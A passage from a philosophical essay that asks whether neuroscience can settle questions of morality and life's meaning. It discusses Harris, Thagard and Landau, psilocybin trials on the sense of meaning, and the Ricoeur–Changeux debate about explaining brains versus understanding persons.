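Harris says that the well-being of the whole group is the only global standard, but this does not supply a value for w. The challenge entry *Can Science Justify Universal Human Rights?* points out that he also says flourishing should be available to everyone and not just a privileged few, which seems to favour two clinics. The biologist Jerry Coyne sided with Harris against Born in *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014) and saw no serious competitor to a consequentialism that "might be construed in a Rawlsian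 fashion". John Rawls gave priority to the worst off, so this version would recommend two clinics, while simply adding up well-being would recommend one.

Harris admits that collective well-being is difficult, but compares its puzzles to Zeno's argument that nobody can cross a room, because they must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. Mathematicians eventually explained how an infinite series of distances can have a finite sum, but everyone already knew that people can cross rooms, so they knew what the explanation had to show. Nobody has a similar way to check which value of w is correct. Harris could also call the two policies separate peaks of equal height, but the charity would need to know how to weigh the villagers' scores before it could tell that the heights were equal.

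Naturalists like Boyd have the same difficulty. Total well-being is a natural property, and so is well-being with extra weight for the worst off. Researchers could measure either one, but they would have to know which of them was goodness. They might discover that most people reason as if that weight, w, were 1.4, but this would be a fact about what people value.

Churchland's approach is more helpful here because it encourages the charity to look for a third plan. Suppose a nurse with a motorbike could visit the hills from a medium-sized clinic by the river, leaving the river villagers at 85 and the hill villagers at 45. Anyone whose value of w lies between 0.2 and 6 would prefer this plan to both of the others, so most people could support it without agreeing on a number. A strict follower of Rawls's rule would still want two clinics, because they would give the hill villagers 50 points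 instead of 45.

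## Paul Thagard and Iddo Landau on the brain and the meaning of life

Harris and Churchland write mainly about morality, but Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, wrote about what makes life meaningful. In *The Brain and the Meaning of Life* (2010), he argued that love, work and play do. His approach, which he calls "neural naturalism", relies on experimental evidence rather than religion or intuition. Iddo Landau replied in *Neurology, psychology, and the meaning of life* (2012) that brain research has almost nothing to contribute to the subject, and that completing it would not change this.

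### Love, work and play

Thagard uses all three words broadly. Love covers friendship and other good relationships as well as romance, work is any deliberate activity for pay, and play is whatever people do for enjoyment, from tennis to collecting coins. His argument runs roughly like this:

> People need relatedness, competence and autonomy in order to live as human beings.
> Love, work and play help people to meet these needs.
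> Therefore love, work and play make life meaningful.

Relatedness is a sense of closeness to others. Competence means mastering challenges in the physical and social worlds, and autonomy is the feeling that one chooses and endorses one's activities. People who lacked all three might survive, but Thagard would not say they were living a properly human life.

Thagard does not think that a goal is valuable just because many people value it, and he agrees with Hume that values do not follow from facts. For example, he thinks the life of a happy drug addict has no meaning, even if the drugs do the addict no lasting harm. Thagard uses the appeal to needs to argue from what people value to what is worth valuing.

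Much of Thagard's evidence is psychological, such as findings that widowhood and divorce make people less satisfied with their lives and that losing a job makes them less happy. A hostile review of *The Brain and the Meaning of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that his list of needs comes from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, not from brain research.

Thagard also cites brain scans of people in love, which show increased activity in two areas involved with dopamine, the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens. Cocaine activates the same areas. In another experiment, the hormone oxytocin increased people's trust in one another by 17% in a game played for money. Thagard's model of emotion, EMOCON, shows how brain areas might produce feelings by combining judgements about a situation with perceptions of the body. In a summary for the blog Page 99 Test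 (2010), he traces the three needs to the brain's emotional operations. In his view, finding these needs in the brain proves that they are deep and biological, not only psychological.

The theory does little to help the engineer decide. She could probably find competence and autonomy in either job, and the charity job might leave her less time with her daughter. Thagard does not explain how to balance love, work and play when they conflict, a criticism made in the review.

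### Nihilists and Thagard's starting point

Landau argues that Thagard assumes, instead of showing, that nihilists are wrong to think life is meaningless or not worth living. Love, work and play may be necessary for living as a human being, but this makes life worthwhile only if living as a human being is worthwhile, which nihilists deny. They could accept all of Thagard's psychology and neuroscience without changing their minds. Nobody would object to Thagard's assumption in most discussions, but he opens his book with Albert Camus's question of whether there is any reason not to kill oneself, so he can hardly take the answer for granted.

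Thagard also says that most people are happy, and that this counts against nihilism. Landau replies that many nihilists do not claim that life contains more suffering than happiness. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because pain and pleasure are not symmetrical:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good |
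| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad |

On this view, someone who never exists avoids the pain of life and loses nothing by missing the pleasure, so even a very happy life is worse than never existing. A happiness survey could not refute Benatar, because it measures only what happens to people who exist. But if the absence of pleasure deprives nobody, it is not clear who benefits from the absence of pain, and perhaps the table should list that absence as "not bad" too. This objection is philosophical, and a brain scan would not help to decide whether it succeeds.

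### The prisoner and the ascetic

Landau's second objection is that Thagard has a particular picture of a good life, which many people reasonably reject. A human rights activist in solitary confinement in the Soviet Union has no contact with anyone, no challenges to master and almost no choice about what she does, but many people would say that her life may still be meaningful if she keeps her ideals. An ascetic who spends his days in prayer may have little relatedness or competence in Thagard's sense, and may find that company distracts him and makes his life less meaningful. Landau adds that individual autonomy has not been a common ideal in human history. For many centuries, people admired loyal service to their superiors.

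Thagard could answer that the ascetic's life would have been better still with friends. Landau says that even if this were true, friendship would not be necessary for a meaningful life. Thagard could instead claim only that most people need love, work and play. That is plausible and useful advice, but it would give him no grounds for telling the ascetic that he is wasting his life. Brain science might reveal that the ascetic is lonelier than he admits. If it showed instead that he was perfectly content, Thagard would have to decide whether contentment without relatedness was enough, and his own example of the happy addict suggests that it is not.

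The theory also makes love, work and play valuable only as means. If they are good because they meet needs, and the needs are important because they make us human, then being human seems to be what is valuable in itself. Thagard considers this problem and answers that there is more direct experimental evidence that love, work and play matter to people than that the abstract needs matter. Landau finds this answer puzzling, because if evidence of what matters to people were enough to show what is meaningful, Thagard would not have needed the argument about needs.

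### Love in the spleen

Landau's last objection does not depend on the is-ought gap. He argues that even if Thagard could derive values from facts, or only wanted to know what makes life *feel* meaningful, the findings about the brain would contribute nothing to the argument. People would need relatedness exactly as much as before if scientists discovered that love deactivates the nucleus accumbens, involves a different brain area, or even happens in the spleen.

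Something similar has happened with one of Thagard's examples. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment on oxytocin and trust with several hundred people and found no overall effect, but this gave no one a reason to change their view of love.

Landau also argues that we learn nothing from brain processes until we connect them with what people do and feel. Suppose doctors see that some area of a man's brain has stopped working. They will call this damage if he can no longer follow a simple description, but a recovery if he has stopped believing that the CIA is following him. Similarly, scientists call a part of the brain a "fear centre" because people are afraid when it is active, and would rename it if they found it also produced greed.

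The claim that a need is biological because it has a neural basis is no stronger, since every desire has a neural basis, including the desire for another biscuit. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a further problem for Thagard. The brain's reward system responds both to satisfied needs and to trivial pleasures, so someone who based meaning on its activity might have to conclude that the most meaningful life is the one that stimulates it most, a conclusion Thagard wants to avoid.

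Landau concludes that even if scientists could match every thought and sensation to a brain process, their knowledge would be "completely irrelevant for almost all of the important questions" about life's meaning. We would still have to ask people how they felt, and we would learn from their answers rather than from the scans.

The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. Neuroscience might provide evidence for determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything we think and do. Some philosophers believe determinism would make life meaningless, but whether they are right would remain a philosophical question. Brain research might also let doctors give a feeling of meaning to people who lack it. Society would then have to decide who should receive the treatment, whether the state should pay for it, and whether doctors could ever impose it. By curing illnesses such as Parkinson's disease,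 neuroscience can also improve people's lives and so perhaps make them more meaningful, though research on other organs, such as the stomach, can do the same.

### Thagard's reply and the detective

Thagard replied in "Nihilism, Skepticism, and Philosophical Method" (2013) that Landau had mistaken the kind of justification he was offering. Foundationalists justify beliefs by building them on more secure ones. Thagard is a coherentist, who holds that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, like the answers in a crossword. On this view he has to show only that his claims about love, needs and brains support one another better than the alternatives do, and he does not have to derive the value of love from facts about the brain.

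Landau (2012) replies in *Coherentism, brain science, and the meaning of life* that his criticisms apply to both kinds of justification. Nihilists' beliefs also fit together well, and Thagard has not shown that his own fit together better. Coherence with the facts can also favour the wrong values. If psychologists found that most people were lazy, the finding would fit best with the ideal of a lazy life, but it would not make laziness meaningful.

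Landau then compares Thagard's theory with a murder case. A detective believes that Jones killed Smith. There is some evidence that Jones hated Smith, a witness saw someone of Jones's height going into the house, and the tobacco at the scene is a kind that Jones seems to like. These beliefs support one another, and the case would be weaker if it turned out that Jones loved Smith or couldn't stand the tobacco. But the claim that work makes life meaningful fits equally well with activity in area A of the brain and with activity in area B, so discovering that the activity is in A doesn't support the claim in the way that the tobacco supports the detective's belief.

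Coherentism helps Thagard more against the nihilist than Landau allows. Jonathan Birch (2023), in *What is the meaning of life?*, compares doubts about life's value with the doubts of a sceptic who says that our senses might always deceive us. Few people think they must refute that sceptic from premises the sceptic accepts before they can trust their eyes. In the same way, someone might reasonably keep the belief that life is worth living because it fits with so much else that they believe, such as that a child's death is a terrible loss. But these supporting beliefs are themselves about value, and people held them long before anyone could scan a brain. (Landau is no nihilist himself. Birch explains that in a later book he questions whether death and suffering give us good reason to doubt life's value at all.)

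### Brain findings that changed psychology

The spleen example works very well against findings about *where* something happens in the body, but other findings have changed ideas about what there is to find. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he became much better at it, although he did not remember having practised. Results like this persuaded psychologists that remembering an event and learning a skill depend on different systems, and that "memory" is not one thing. Experiments on dopamine similarly separated wanting a reward from liking it.

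Landau could point out that Milner learned this by watching Molaison draw, and that she would have learned the same thing if an operation on his spleen had somehow caused the problem. That is true, but wherever the two memory systems were located, it mattered that damage to one left the other intact. People had not discovered this fact about how they are built by reflecting on their own memories.

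A finding of this kind can weaken a psychological premise in Thagard's argument, much as the discovery that Jones dislikes the tobacco would weaken the case against him. In *Meaning-Making Neurons*, a review of the book for *Science*, Shermer describes the brain areas active in people in love as associated with extremely positive feelings. But if dopamine mainly drives wanting, the scans may show how much lovers crave each other rather than how much they enjoy being together, and many people crave a partner who makes them miserable.

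Landau also gives too much authority to people's reports of their feelings. If a brain-reading device had a good enough record of predictions, we might be justified in using it to correct those reports. Suppose the engineer says she isn't lonely, but a well-tested scan indicates that she is. If she then cries when an old friend telephones and sleeps better after seeing him, she ought to take the scan seriously. Landau's claim about knowing everything is therefore too strong when applied to what people feel and need, though it is much more convincing about what is worth needing, because no scan of the ascetic could show whether a life of solitary prayer is worthwhile.

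### Giving people a feeling of meaning

Landau imagined treatments that would make life feel meaningful. Psilocybin, the drug in "magic mushrooms", already has this effect on some people. In a trial published in 2006, the psychopharmacologist Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave a high dose to 36 adults who had never taken a hallucinogen. In another session, the volunteers took methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant the researchers chose to make it harder to tell which drug had been given. After psilocybin, 61% of the volunteers met the researchers' standard for a full mystical experience, compared with 11% after methylphenidate. Two months later, 67% ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, and some compared it with the birth of a first child. Friends, relatives and colleagues also noticed small improvements in how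 the volunteers behaved.

A follow-up, *Mystical-type experiences occasioned by psilocybin mediate the attribution of personal meaning* (2008), found that 58% still ranked the session that highly after fourteen months. Nearly a third of the volunteers felt strong or extreme fear at some point. All the volunteers regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities, which made them an unusual group.

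Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*, gave the drug to people who think about such experiences for a living. They randomly assigned 13 clergy to take it soon and 16 to wait. Six months after screening, the first group reported greater improvements in their religious practices, their effectiveness as religious leaders and their moods. Twenty-four people eventually completed two sessions. Sixteen months after the second, they rated at least one of their sessions as follows:

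| Rating | Share of the 24 |
|---|---|
| Among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their life | 96% |
| Among the five most profoundly sacred | 92% |
| Among the five most psychologically meaningful | 79% |
| The single most profound | 42% |

These impressive-looking figures come from a much weaker study than the one from 2006. Nobody took a placebo, and everyone knew whether they had taken psilocybin or were still waiting. The researchers, quoted in PsyPost's *Religious leaders become more effective after two supported psilocybin sessions*, add that the participants were too alike and that some of the questionnaires were unvalidated. Michael Pollan writes in *This is Your Priest on Drugs* that 97% of the participants were white and 76% were Christian. They had answered an advertisement for research on "Psilocybin and Sacred Experience", and the statistician Andrew Gelman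 told Pollan that people who are promised a sacred experience will sometimes have one. Hunt Priest, an Episcopal minister who took part, said before taking the capsule that he was nervous. He remembers being told, in effect, that he should be, because he was about to meet God.

The study also had undisclosed conflicts of interest. A Johns Hopkins review board found that two people who helped pay for the research had also worked on it. One did so without approval, and the other led the analysis of what participants said about their sessions.

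Expectation probably does not explain everything. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, a 2019 study of people on a mindfulness retreat, 35% of those who took psilocybin ranked the experience among the five most meaningful of their lives, and another 50% put it in the top ten. Most of those who took a placebo compared their experience with things that happen once a month, once a year or every five years. But most people can tell when they have taken a powerful hallucinogen, so a placebo does not remove expectation completely.

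People also don't have to become more religious for the drug to affect their sense of purpose. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (2026), average scores for sense of purpose rose by 0.53 after either 10 or 25 milligrams and by 0.13 after a placebo, while scores for religiousness hardly changed in any group.

### What the feeling is evidence for

These ratings are good evidence that psilocybin can make people feel that something matters enormously. Whether they are also evidence of what *is* meaningful depends on the kind of meaning.

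Some participants thought they had learned something about the universe. Pollan quotes a rabbi who realised that "my very breath is God". Everything we experience has a cause in the brain, including the sight of a real tree, so the fact that a drug acting on the brain caused the rabbi's experience is not enough reason to dismiss it. But people usually see a tree because one is in front of them, and would not see it otherwise. The rabbi had the experience after taking a capsule in a research study, and would probably have had it whether or not God existed. If so, the experience is weak evidence that God exists, for the same reason that a drug-induced urge to gamble is weak evidence that gambling is worthwhile.

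Rita Powell, an Episcopal chaplain at Harvard, found neither joy nor revelation in her session. "There was nothing", she said, and she declined to take the drug again. By the same argument, her experience is no better evidence that the universe is empty than the rabbi's is that it is full of God.

A believer may reply that psilocybin helps people see what was there all along, as glasses do. But people can confirm that glasses work by walking up to a blurred sign and reading it, and nobody can check a vision of ultimate reality in this way. One detail of Priest's session could be checked. He later described one of his guides touching his head, but according to Pollan, a university review of the video recordings contradicted his account.

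Even an accurate vision of a cosmic purpose might not give anyone's life meaning. Thomas Nagel imagined discovering that other creatures were raising human beings for food. We would then have a purpose, but hardly one that made our lives meaningful. Birch concludes from this example that a higher purpose would have to be one we could understand and endorse. People who saw such a purpose under psilocybin would therefore still have to consider, preferably after the drug had worn off, whether to endorse it.

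Meaning *in* life is different, because a person's feelings may be part of what makes a life meaningful. When Priest joined the study, he was burned out and felt that his ministry had become mostly administration. On Susan Wolf's theory, if looking after a congregation is worthwhile, the drug may have made his life more meaningful, and not just made it feel that way, by restoring his enthusiasm. If the man intent on keeping his 3,732 hairs took the same capsule and came to see his task as sacred, the same change might occur in his brain as in Priest's. But Wolf would have to say that his life was no more meaningful than before, because the task does not deserve his devotion. A subjectivist would say that both lives had gained meaning. Neither the ratings nor a scan could show whether Wolf or the subjectivist is right.

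### Burton on why argument may not help

The neurologist Robert Burton argues in *On Being Certain* (2008) that the feeling of knowing something is a sensation the brain produces involuntarily, not a conclusion we reach by reasoning. He takes a similar view of the sense of meaning. We cannot decide to have it, or easily argue ourselves into or out of it. Some epileptic seizures begin with an overwhelming feeling that everything is clear and makes sense, although the person has learned nothing new.

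If Burton is right, we should be careful in interpreting the questionnaires that researchers use to identify mystical experiences. *Secular Mysticism* explains that these drew on the work of the philosophers William James and Walter Stace, and that they measure, among other things, "noesis", a sense of having gained knowledge. A high score shows that someone felt they had learned a deep truth, but on Burton's account the brain can produce that feeling whether or not they have learned one.

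Tolstoy's crisis, which Birch describes from Tolstoy's *Confession*, shows both the appeal and the limits of Burton's view. Tolstoy had a large family, a country estate and worldwide fame as the author of *War and Peace*. By Thagard's standard, he had most of what makes a life meaningful. But he came to think that his life might have no value, because he would die, his work would one day be forgotten and the world was full of suffering. Reminding him of his wife and his novels would probably not have helped much.

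Tolstoy believed that these thoughts had caused his despair. But the despair may have come first and made the thoughts seem more convincing, and with a complete neuroscience he could presumably have found out which came first. If the despair came first, he would have had a reason to distrust how hopeless everything seemed, and perhaps to see a doctor. He still would not have had an answer to his argument that death makes achievements worthless, because a depressed person can make a sound argument.

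The sense of meaning also responds to reasons more than Burton's comparison with a sensation suggests. The engineer would probably lose much of her feeling for the malaria charity if she discovered that its mosquito nets never reached a village. Her feeling gives her some evidence about the charity if it depends on whether the nets arrive, but almost none if it would survive any news about them. She could learn from a good enough scan which is the case. But to know that her feeling should depend on the nets, she would already have to believe that protecting children from malaria is worthwhile.

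## Paul Ricoeur's reply to Jean-Pierre Changeux: explaining a brain and understanding a person

Landau's disagreement with Thagard continues an older dispute about whether describing a brain and understanding a person are the same kind of work. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur argued against the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux that they are not. Their book-length conversation came out in French in 1998 and in English as *What Makes Us Think?* (2000).

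Changeux studied the molecules that receive chemical signals between nerve cells, and wrote about the brain for general readers in *Neuronal Man*. Soon after the book appeared, he gave a talk to a working group of France's national bioethics committee, and the debate that followed put him in a difficult position. In his opening remarks to Ricoeur, he asks, "How can neuronal man be a moral subject?" He wanted a joyful, humanist ethics that did not depend on religion, and he wondered whether progress in brain science called for reconsidering Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. In *Hanging together*, Curnow quotes him asking whether people could build a secular ethics that "goes beyond cultural differences".

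At times Changeux asks only whether knowledge of the brain could enrich ethical reflection, and hardly anyone would deny that it could. He also argues, more boldly, that moral rules build on dispositions that evolution gave us, such as sympathy and a reluctance to do violence. Ricoeur replied that we can look back through evolution for the roots of the golden rule only because we already have the golden rule. *Bioethics and Philosophy*, a review on the DNA Learning Center's website, adds that our destructive impulses are just as deeply rooted in our biology. A biologist would therefore find both sympathy and cruelty in human nature, and would need some further reason to build morality on sympathy.

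### Two ways of talking about one person

People speak of neurons and connections when they talk about the brain, but when they talk about their lives they speak of knowledge, actions and feelings, which involve intentions, motives and values. Ricoeur's main claim is that neither way of talking can be reduced to the other or derived from it. He thought that neuroscientists and philosophers give two descriptions of a single reality, as Meireles explains in *Alguns desafios de um discurso comum entre as neurociências e a filosofia*, and he did not believe in a separate soul.

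The Guts of FCA's *NOTES* (2009), a blogger's collection of quotations from the book, includes several of Ricoeur's arguments. He says that "I think with my brain" differs from "I grasp with my hands", presumably because I can feel my hand close but never notice my brain at work. He calls the brain the "substrate" of thought, meaning that nobody could think without one. But he denies that knowing the substrate is enough, since "an understanding of the basement doesn't give me an understanding of the building".

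Ricoeur also repeatedly asked what knowledge of the brain adds to a person's understanding of their own life. According to the DNA Learning Center's reviewer, Changeux kept putting off an answer. Changeux could have mentioned the Parkinson's patients whose medication gave them an urge to gamble, but Ricoeur would not accept evidence from patients with brain damage, whose experience he considered atypical.

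Even if experience simply is the activity of the brain, as the same reviewer believes, the reviewer's conclusion that the two ways of talking are really one doesn't follow. When a chess player gives checkmate with a bishop, moving the wood and giving checkmate are a single event, but a physicist who tracked every atom of the bishop would still need the rules of chess to know that the game was over.

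Ricoeur's claim has a different weakness, which is that separate vocabularies can later be connected, as physicists connected those for heat and the motion of molecules. Changeux hoped to do the same for psychology and neuroscience with the term "mental object", which he meant to belong to both. Ricoeur called the term illegitimate, and Changeux replied that it was "intentionally illegitimate". Changeux was entitled to try, since biologists used the word "gene" for decades before they knew what genes were made of. To show that he could not succeed, Ricoeur needed to explain why neurons and reasons differ in a way that heat and molecular motion do not.

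### Pascal's joy

The psychologist Howard Gardner recounts an exchange between the two men in a review quoted in Neuroanthropology's *Brain vs Philosophy Howard Gardner Gets Us Across* (2008). Changeux suggested that if scientists could have scanned Teresa of Avila, a sixteenth-century mystic, during her ecstasies, they might have learned whether she was hallucinating or having epileptic fits. He added that the mathematician Blaise Pascal had hallucinations too. Ricoeur objected that when Pascal wrote "Joy, joy, tears of joy!" it was "something entirely different". He accused Changeux of combining "a rich neuronal discourse and an impoverished psychological discourse".

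The words come from a short text Pascal wrote about the night of 23 November 1654. It begins with the time, from about half past ten to half past midnight, and the word "Fire". Pascal then names the God of Abraham, Isaac and Jacob, "not of the philosophers". He kept the paper sewn into his coat, where a servant found it after Pascal died. Changeux told Ricoeur in response that the text suggested temporal lobe epilepsy. Ricoeur replied that one must then turn to what the patient says, to "an account, a fragment of discourse".

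Ricoeur was right that Changeux relied on such an account. Nobody had scanned Pascal, so the only evidence for the epilepsy was the text, which Changeux read as a doctor reads a case history. A scan showing a seizure might have explained why the joy came that night and why it was so strong. But to learn what Pascal was joyful about, we would still have to know what he meant by contrasting two ideas of God. A complete neuroscience might let scientists decode the words from his brain, but they would then have the same text we have and would still need to interpret it.

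However, Ricoeur had no good reason to call Pascal's joy "entirely different" from what Changeux described, because Pascal could have had a seizure and also felt joy about God.

Gardner proposes a compromise. He expects science to explain perception almost completely, but to explain gradually less as we move towards language, morality, religion and art, where we increasingly need history and interpretation. This is a sensible way to divide the work on Pascal. But historians also deal in facts, so adding history to neuroscience would help us understand Pascal's faith without showing whether he was right to have it.

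### Dilthey, Weber and Wittgenstein

The contrast between explaining and understanding goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, who wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. He argued that natural scientists observe separate events and have to guess what connects them. A person who sees lightning and then hears thunder, for example, does not perceive the link between them. Dilthey thought that in our own mental life we experience the connections themselves. A man angered by an insult feels his anger arise from it and needs no hypothesis to link the two.

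The choice blindness experiments are strong evidence against this argument. People who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected seemed to experience a connection that did not exist. In later work, Dilthey relied more on things people make, such as letters, laws and buildings, which others can examine and argue about. Ricoeur took up this approach and rejected any sharp opposition between explaining and understanding. He liked to say that explaining more helps us understand better. Delpech's *Understanding Better by Explaining More* (2024), which takes its title from this slogan, concludes that nobody has yet found a definitive link between the stories people tell about themselves and processes in their neurons, but that explanatory models still enrich our understanding.

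In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, Max Weber, a founder of sociology, quoted Tolstoy's complaint that science is meaningless because it does not tell us what to do or how to live. Weber agreed that science does not tell us this. He argued that every science takes for granted that its results are worth having, and that people's deepest values conflict in ways no finding can resolve. Someone who follows the Sermon on the Mount and turns the other cheek can disagree with someone who thinks it undignified not to resist evil, even if they agree on every fact.

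Weber still thought that, besides supplying facts and techniques, science could help people see what their decisions commit them to. Suppose the engineer says that all children matter equally, but would not give up one of her daughter's music lessons to protect another child from malaria. A scientist could show her how many mosquito nets the price of a lesson would buy. She would then have to change her behaviour or admit that she does not believe what she says. Weber thought that science could not determine which she should do.

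Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus* (1921) that even when people have answered every possible scientific question, "the problems of life remain completely untouched". People often quote the remark in support of views like Ricoeur's, but Wittgenstein went on to say that no question is then left. He argued that a sentence has meaning only if it pictures a possible fact. In his view, the sciences together would picture all the facts, and value is not one of them, so nobody could ask a meaningful question about it. He thought the problem of life is solved when it vanishes, and that people who have solved it this way cannot say what the solution was.

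This argument counts against Ricoeur as much as Changeux, because it leaves no room for a second kind of discourse. It also rests on a theory of meaning that Wittgenstein later abandoned. The engineer's question "Should I go?" does not picture a fact, but she and anyone she asks for advice understand it.

### The space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars offered a better explanation of why neurons and reasons differ. If a person says that a room is at 30 degrees, we can ask how they know, and they should have an answer, but it would be silly to ask this of a thermometer that reliably shows the same temperature. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that when we say someone *knows* something, we are placing their state in the "space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", and not just describing it.

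Other philosophers have applied the idea to actions. Suppose the engineer finally signs her letter of resignation. We can describe this act in two ways:

| | By its causes | By her reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Why she signed | Activity in her motor cortex moved her hand, after a year in which boredom had strengthened her urge to leave. | The charity's nets save children's lives, and her savings will cover the school fees. |
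| Evidence against this account | Her hand would have moved without that activity. | She would have signed even if she had thought the nets useless. |
| A natural next question | What caused the activity? | Are those good reasons? |

The last row shows the difference Ricoeur needed. Heat could turn out to be the motion of molecules because both terms describe how things are. "Justified" also expresses a judgement that a belief or an act meets some standard. A neuroscientist can describe the engineer's brain in ever greater detail and keep asking what caused each event, but will not address whether the engineer had good reasons without bringing in such a standard.

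Sellars held that science is the final authority on describing and explaining the world, so he did not think scientists would miss any facts. He hoped to join the scientific picture to the language people use for their intentions and obligations.

A naturalist might answer that standards of justification are also facts, like the rules of chess, because communities adopt and enforce them. This is partly true, but looking up the rules settles whether a chess move is legal, while doctors who followed every accepted standard for bleeding patients were still wrong to think it would cure them. The people who corrected them cited evidence that the accepted standards left out, and expected other doctors to see that it mattered.

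### Whether a brain can think

Ricoeur told Changeux he did not understand how a brain could evaluate anything, because "A person––a someone––evaluates". The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed this objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They accuse many scientists of the "mereological fallacy", which means explaining what a whole creature does by saying that a part of it does the same thing. We say that a woman is deciding because of how she hesitates, asks questions and finally acts. Her brain does none of this, so Bennett and Hacker think it makes no sense to say that her brain decides.

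Scruton (2014), in *My Brain and I*, sets out Daniel Dennett's reply that there is no harm in talking about parts of the brain as we talk about a thermostat. We say that it "makes mistakes" or that someone can "trick" it with hot air, and this helps us predict what it will do without suggesting that it is conscious. *Can We Be Epigenetically Proactive?* argues that a brain must evaluate, because it could not learn without preferring some stimuli to others.

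Dennett and the article are right that such language can be useful, provided nobody reads too much into it. A brain "prefers" sugar if its response to sugar makes the animal seek more, but this does not mean that the brain has considered whether sugar is worth having. Bennett and Hacker's objection also matters less than it may seem. Only the whole aeroplane flies, but an engineer who wants to explain its flight should still study the engine. Neuroscientists could stop writing that the brain decides without giving up any of their findings.

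Scruton, a conservative English philosopher, has a different worry about explanations that leave out the person. Evolutionary psychologists call an act altruistic if it benefits another creature and disadvantages the one that performs it. This definition covers both a soldier ant that marches into flames threatening the anthill and an officer who throws himself on a grenade to save his men, but only the officer understands what he is doing and what he is giving up. Scruton also argues that if a sense of honour is enough to explain why the Spartans stayed and died at Thermopylae, a genetic explanation is trivial.

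That conclusion is too strong, because the two explanations answer different questions. Honour may explain why the Spartans stayed when they could have left, while evolution may explain why there are creatures who care about honour. Scruton's argument about the ant and the officer is stronger. A biologist who counted only harms and benefits could not tell them apart, and a description that mentioned the officer's understanding would already be about his reasons.

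In The New Atlantis' *What Neuroscience Cannot Tell Us About Ourselves*, the clinical neuroscientist Raymond Tallis retells a story about Patricia Churchland coming home from a bad day at work. She told her husband that her serotonin had hit bottom, her brain was awash in stress hormones and he should pour her a Chardonnay. Tallis points out that this leaves out why the day was bad. He suggests that perhaps her favourite candidate had not been appointed to a post. Her husband could pour the wine without knowing the reason, but he could not tell her whether she was right to be upset.

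Tallis's main argument is that thoughts and perceptions are *about* things. Light from a glass enters the eye and sets off activity in the brain, yet we see the glass out in front of us. He thinks nothing in a chain of causes could point back to an earlier cause like this, and concludes that brain activity can't be about anything. Changeux's answer to this kind of argument was that a brain state could represent something in the world by being reliably caused by it, much as smoke indicates fire, and by guiding behaviour.

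Ricoeur noticed the limits of that answer. A bullet hole is a sign of a shot only if there was a shot, whereas people can think about things that are absent or have never existed. Scruton's example is Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* on a computer screen. A list of the pixels could describe the image completely without mentioning Venus. Causation cannot explain why the picture is of Venus either, since she does not exist. Botticelli's model, Simonetta Vespucci, was real, but the picture is not of her. Some philosophers have tried to explain such cases by what a brain state evolved to do. If they succeed, scientists may be able to work out from the engineer's brain that she is thinking about malaria. That would answer Tallis, but not the question in the last row of the table.

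### Mary and the colour red

People often confuse these arguments with one that Frank Jackson published in 1982 and later rejected. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's brains when they see it. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, so the physical facts were not all the facts.

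Patricia Churchland answered a similar argument, the philosopher Colin McGinn's claim that a blind man will never understand colour while he remains blind, in a letter to The New York Review of Books (2014). She replied that we should not expect an explanation to produce the thing it explains. She might understand pregnancy in great detail without becoming pregnant, she wrote, and people use different parts of the brain to understand an explanation of colour vision than to see colours. McGinn said she had missed the point. He doubted that the man could know what colour is like without seeing it, but did not expect a theory to make him see.

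Whoever is right about this, Mary lacks an experience that she can get by looking at a tomato, but the engineer may have had every relevant experience, including a year at a similar charity, and still not know whether to go. Someone could also reject Jackson's argument and still agree with Sellars that describing a belief is different from justifying it.

Ricoeur used one name, "phenomenology", for the study of both lived experience and values, which made it harder to see that they raise separate questions. If Jackson was right, a complete neuroscience would leave out how it felt to be Pascal that night. That omission would matter, but even a scientist who shared the feeling would not learn from that whether Pascal should have changed his life because of it.

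### Changeux and Churchland answer McGinn

McGinn had already attacked Changeux in The New York Review of Books, when he reviewed Changeux's later book *The Good, the True, and the Beautiful*. McGinn imagined a brain scientist who founds "neuromathematics" and proposes to replace the study of numbers with the study of mathematicians' brains. The scientist would be confusing numbers with thinking about numbers, and McGinn accused Changeux of making the same mistake about goodness.

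Changeux replied in The New York Review of Books (2013) that he had promised a neuronal "approach" in his subtitle, not an explanation. He said he was looking for the causes of mental activity, not only what accompanies it, and that McGinn's categories might be out of date. McGinn answered that brain science could no more make the is-ought distinction obsolete than botany could undermine classical logic.

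Changeux's first reply is fair, but it makes his project much less ambitious than the one he described to Ricoeur. Searching for causes is an improvement on collecting correlations, but it doesn't answer McGinn's objection. One can know what causes an answer without knowing whether it is right, as with the Pentium's faulty divisions. Changeux may be right that some of our categories will change, as "atom" did after people learned to split atoms. To show that "ought" will change too, he would need a finding from which we could work out what to do without making a value judgement, and he did not offer one.

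Churchland's position is more modest than McGinn suggested. She holds that understanding the brain is necessary for understanding the mind, but not that it is sufficient. She expects neuroscience and psychology to develop together, each correcting the other. McGinn objected that if mental processes *are* brain processes, as Churchland believes, understanding the brain must be sufficient. But people knew water without knowing that it was H2O, and a scientist could likewise know a great deal about a brain process without recognising it as a person's grief.

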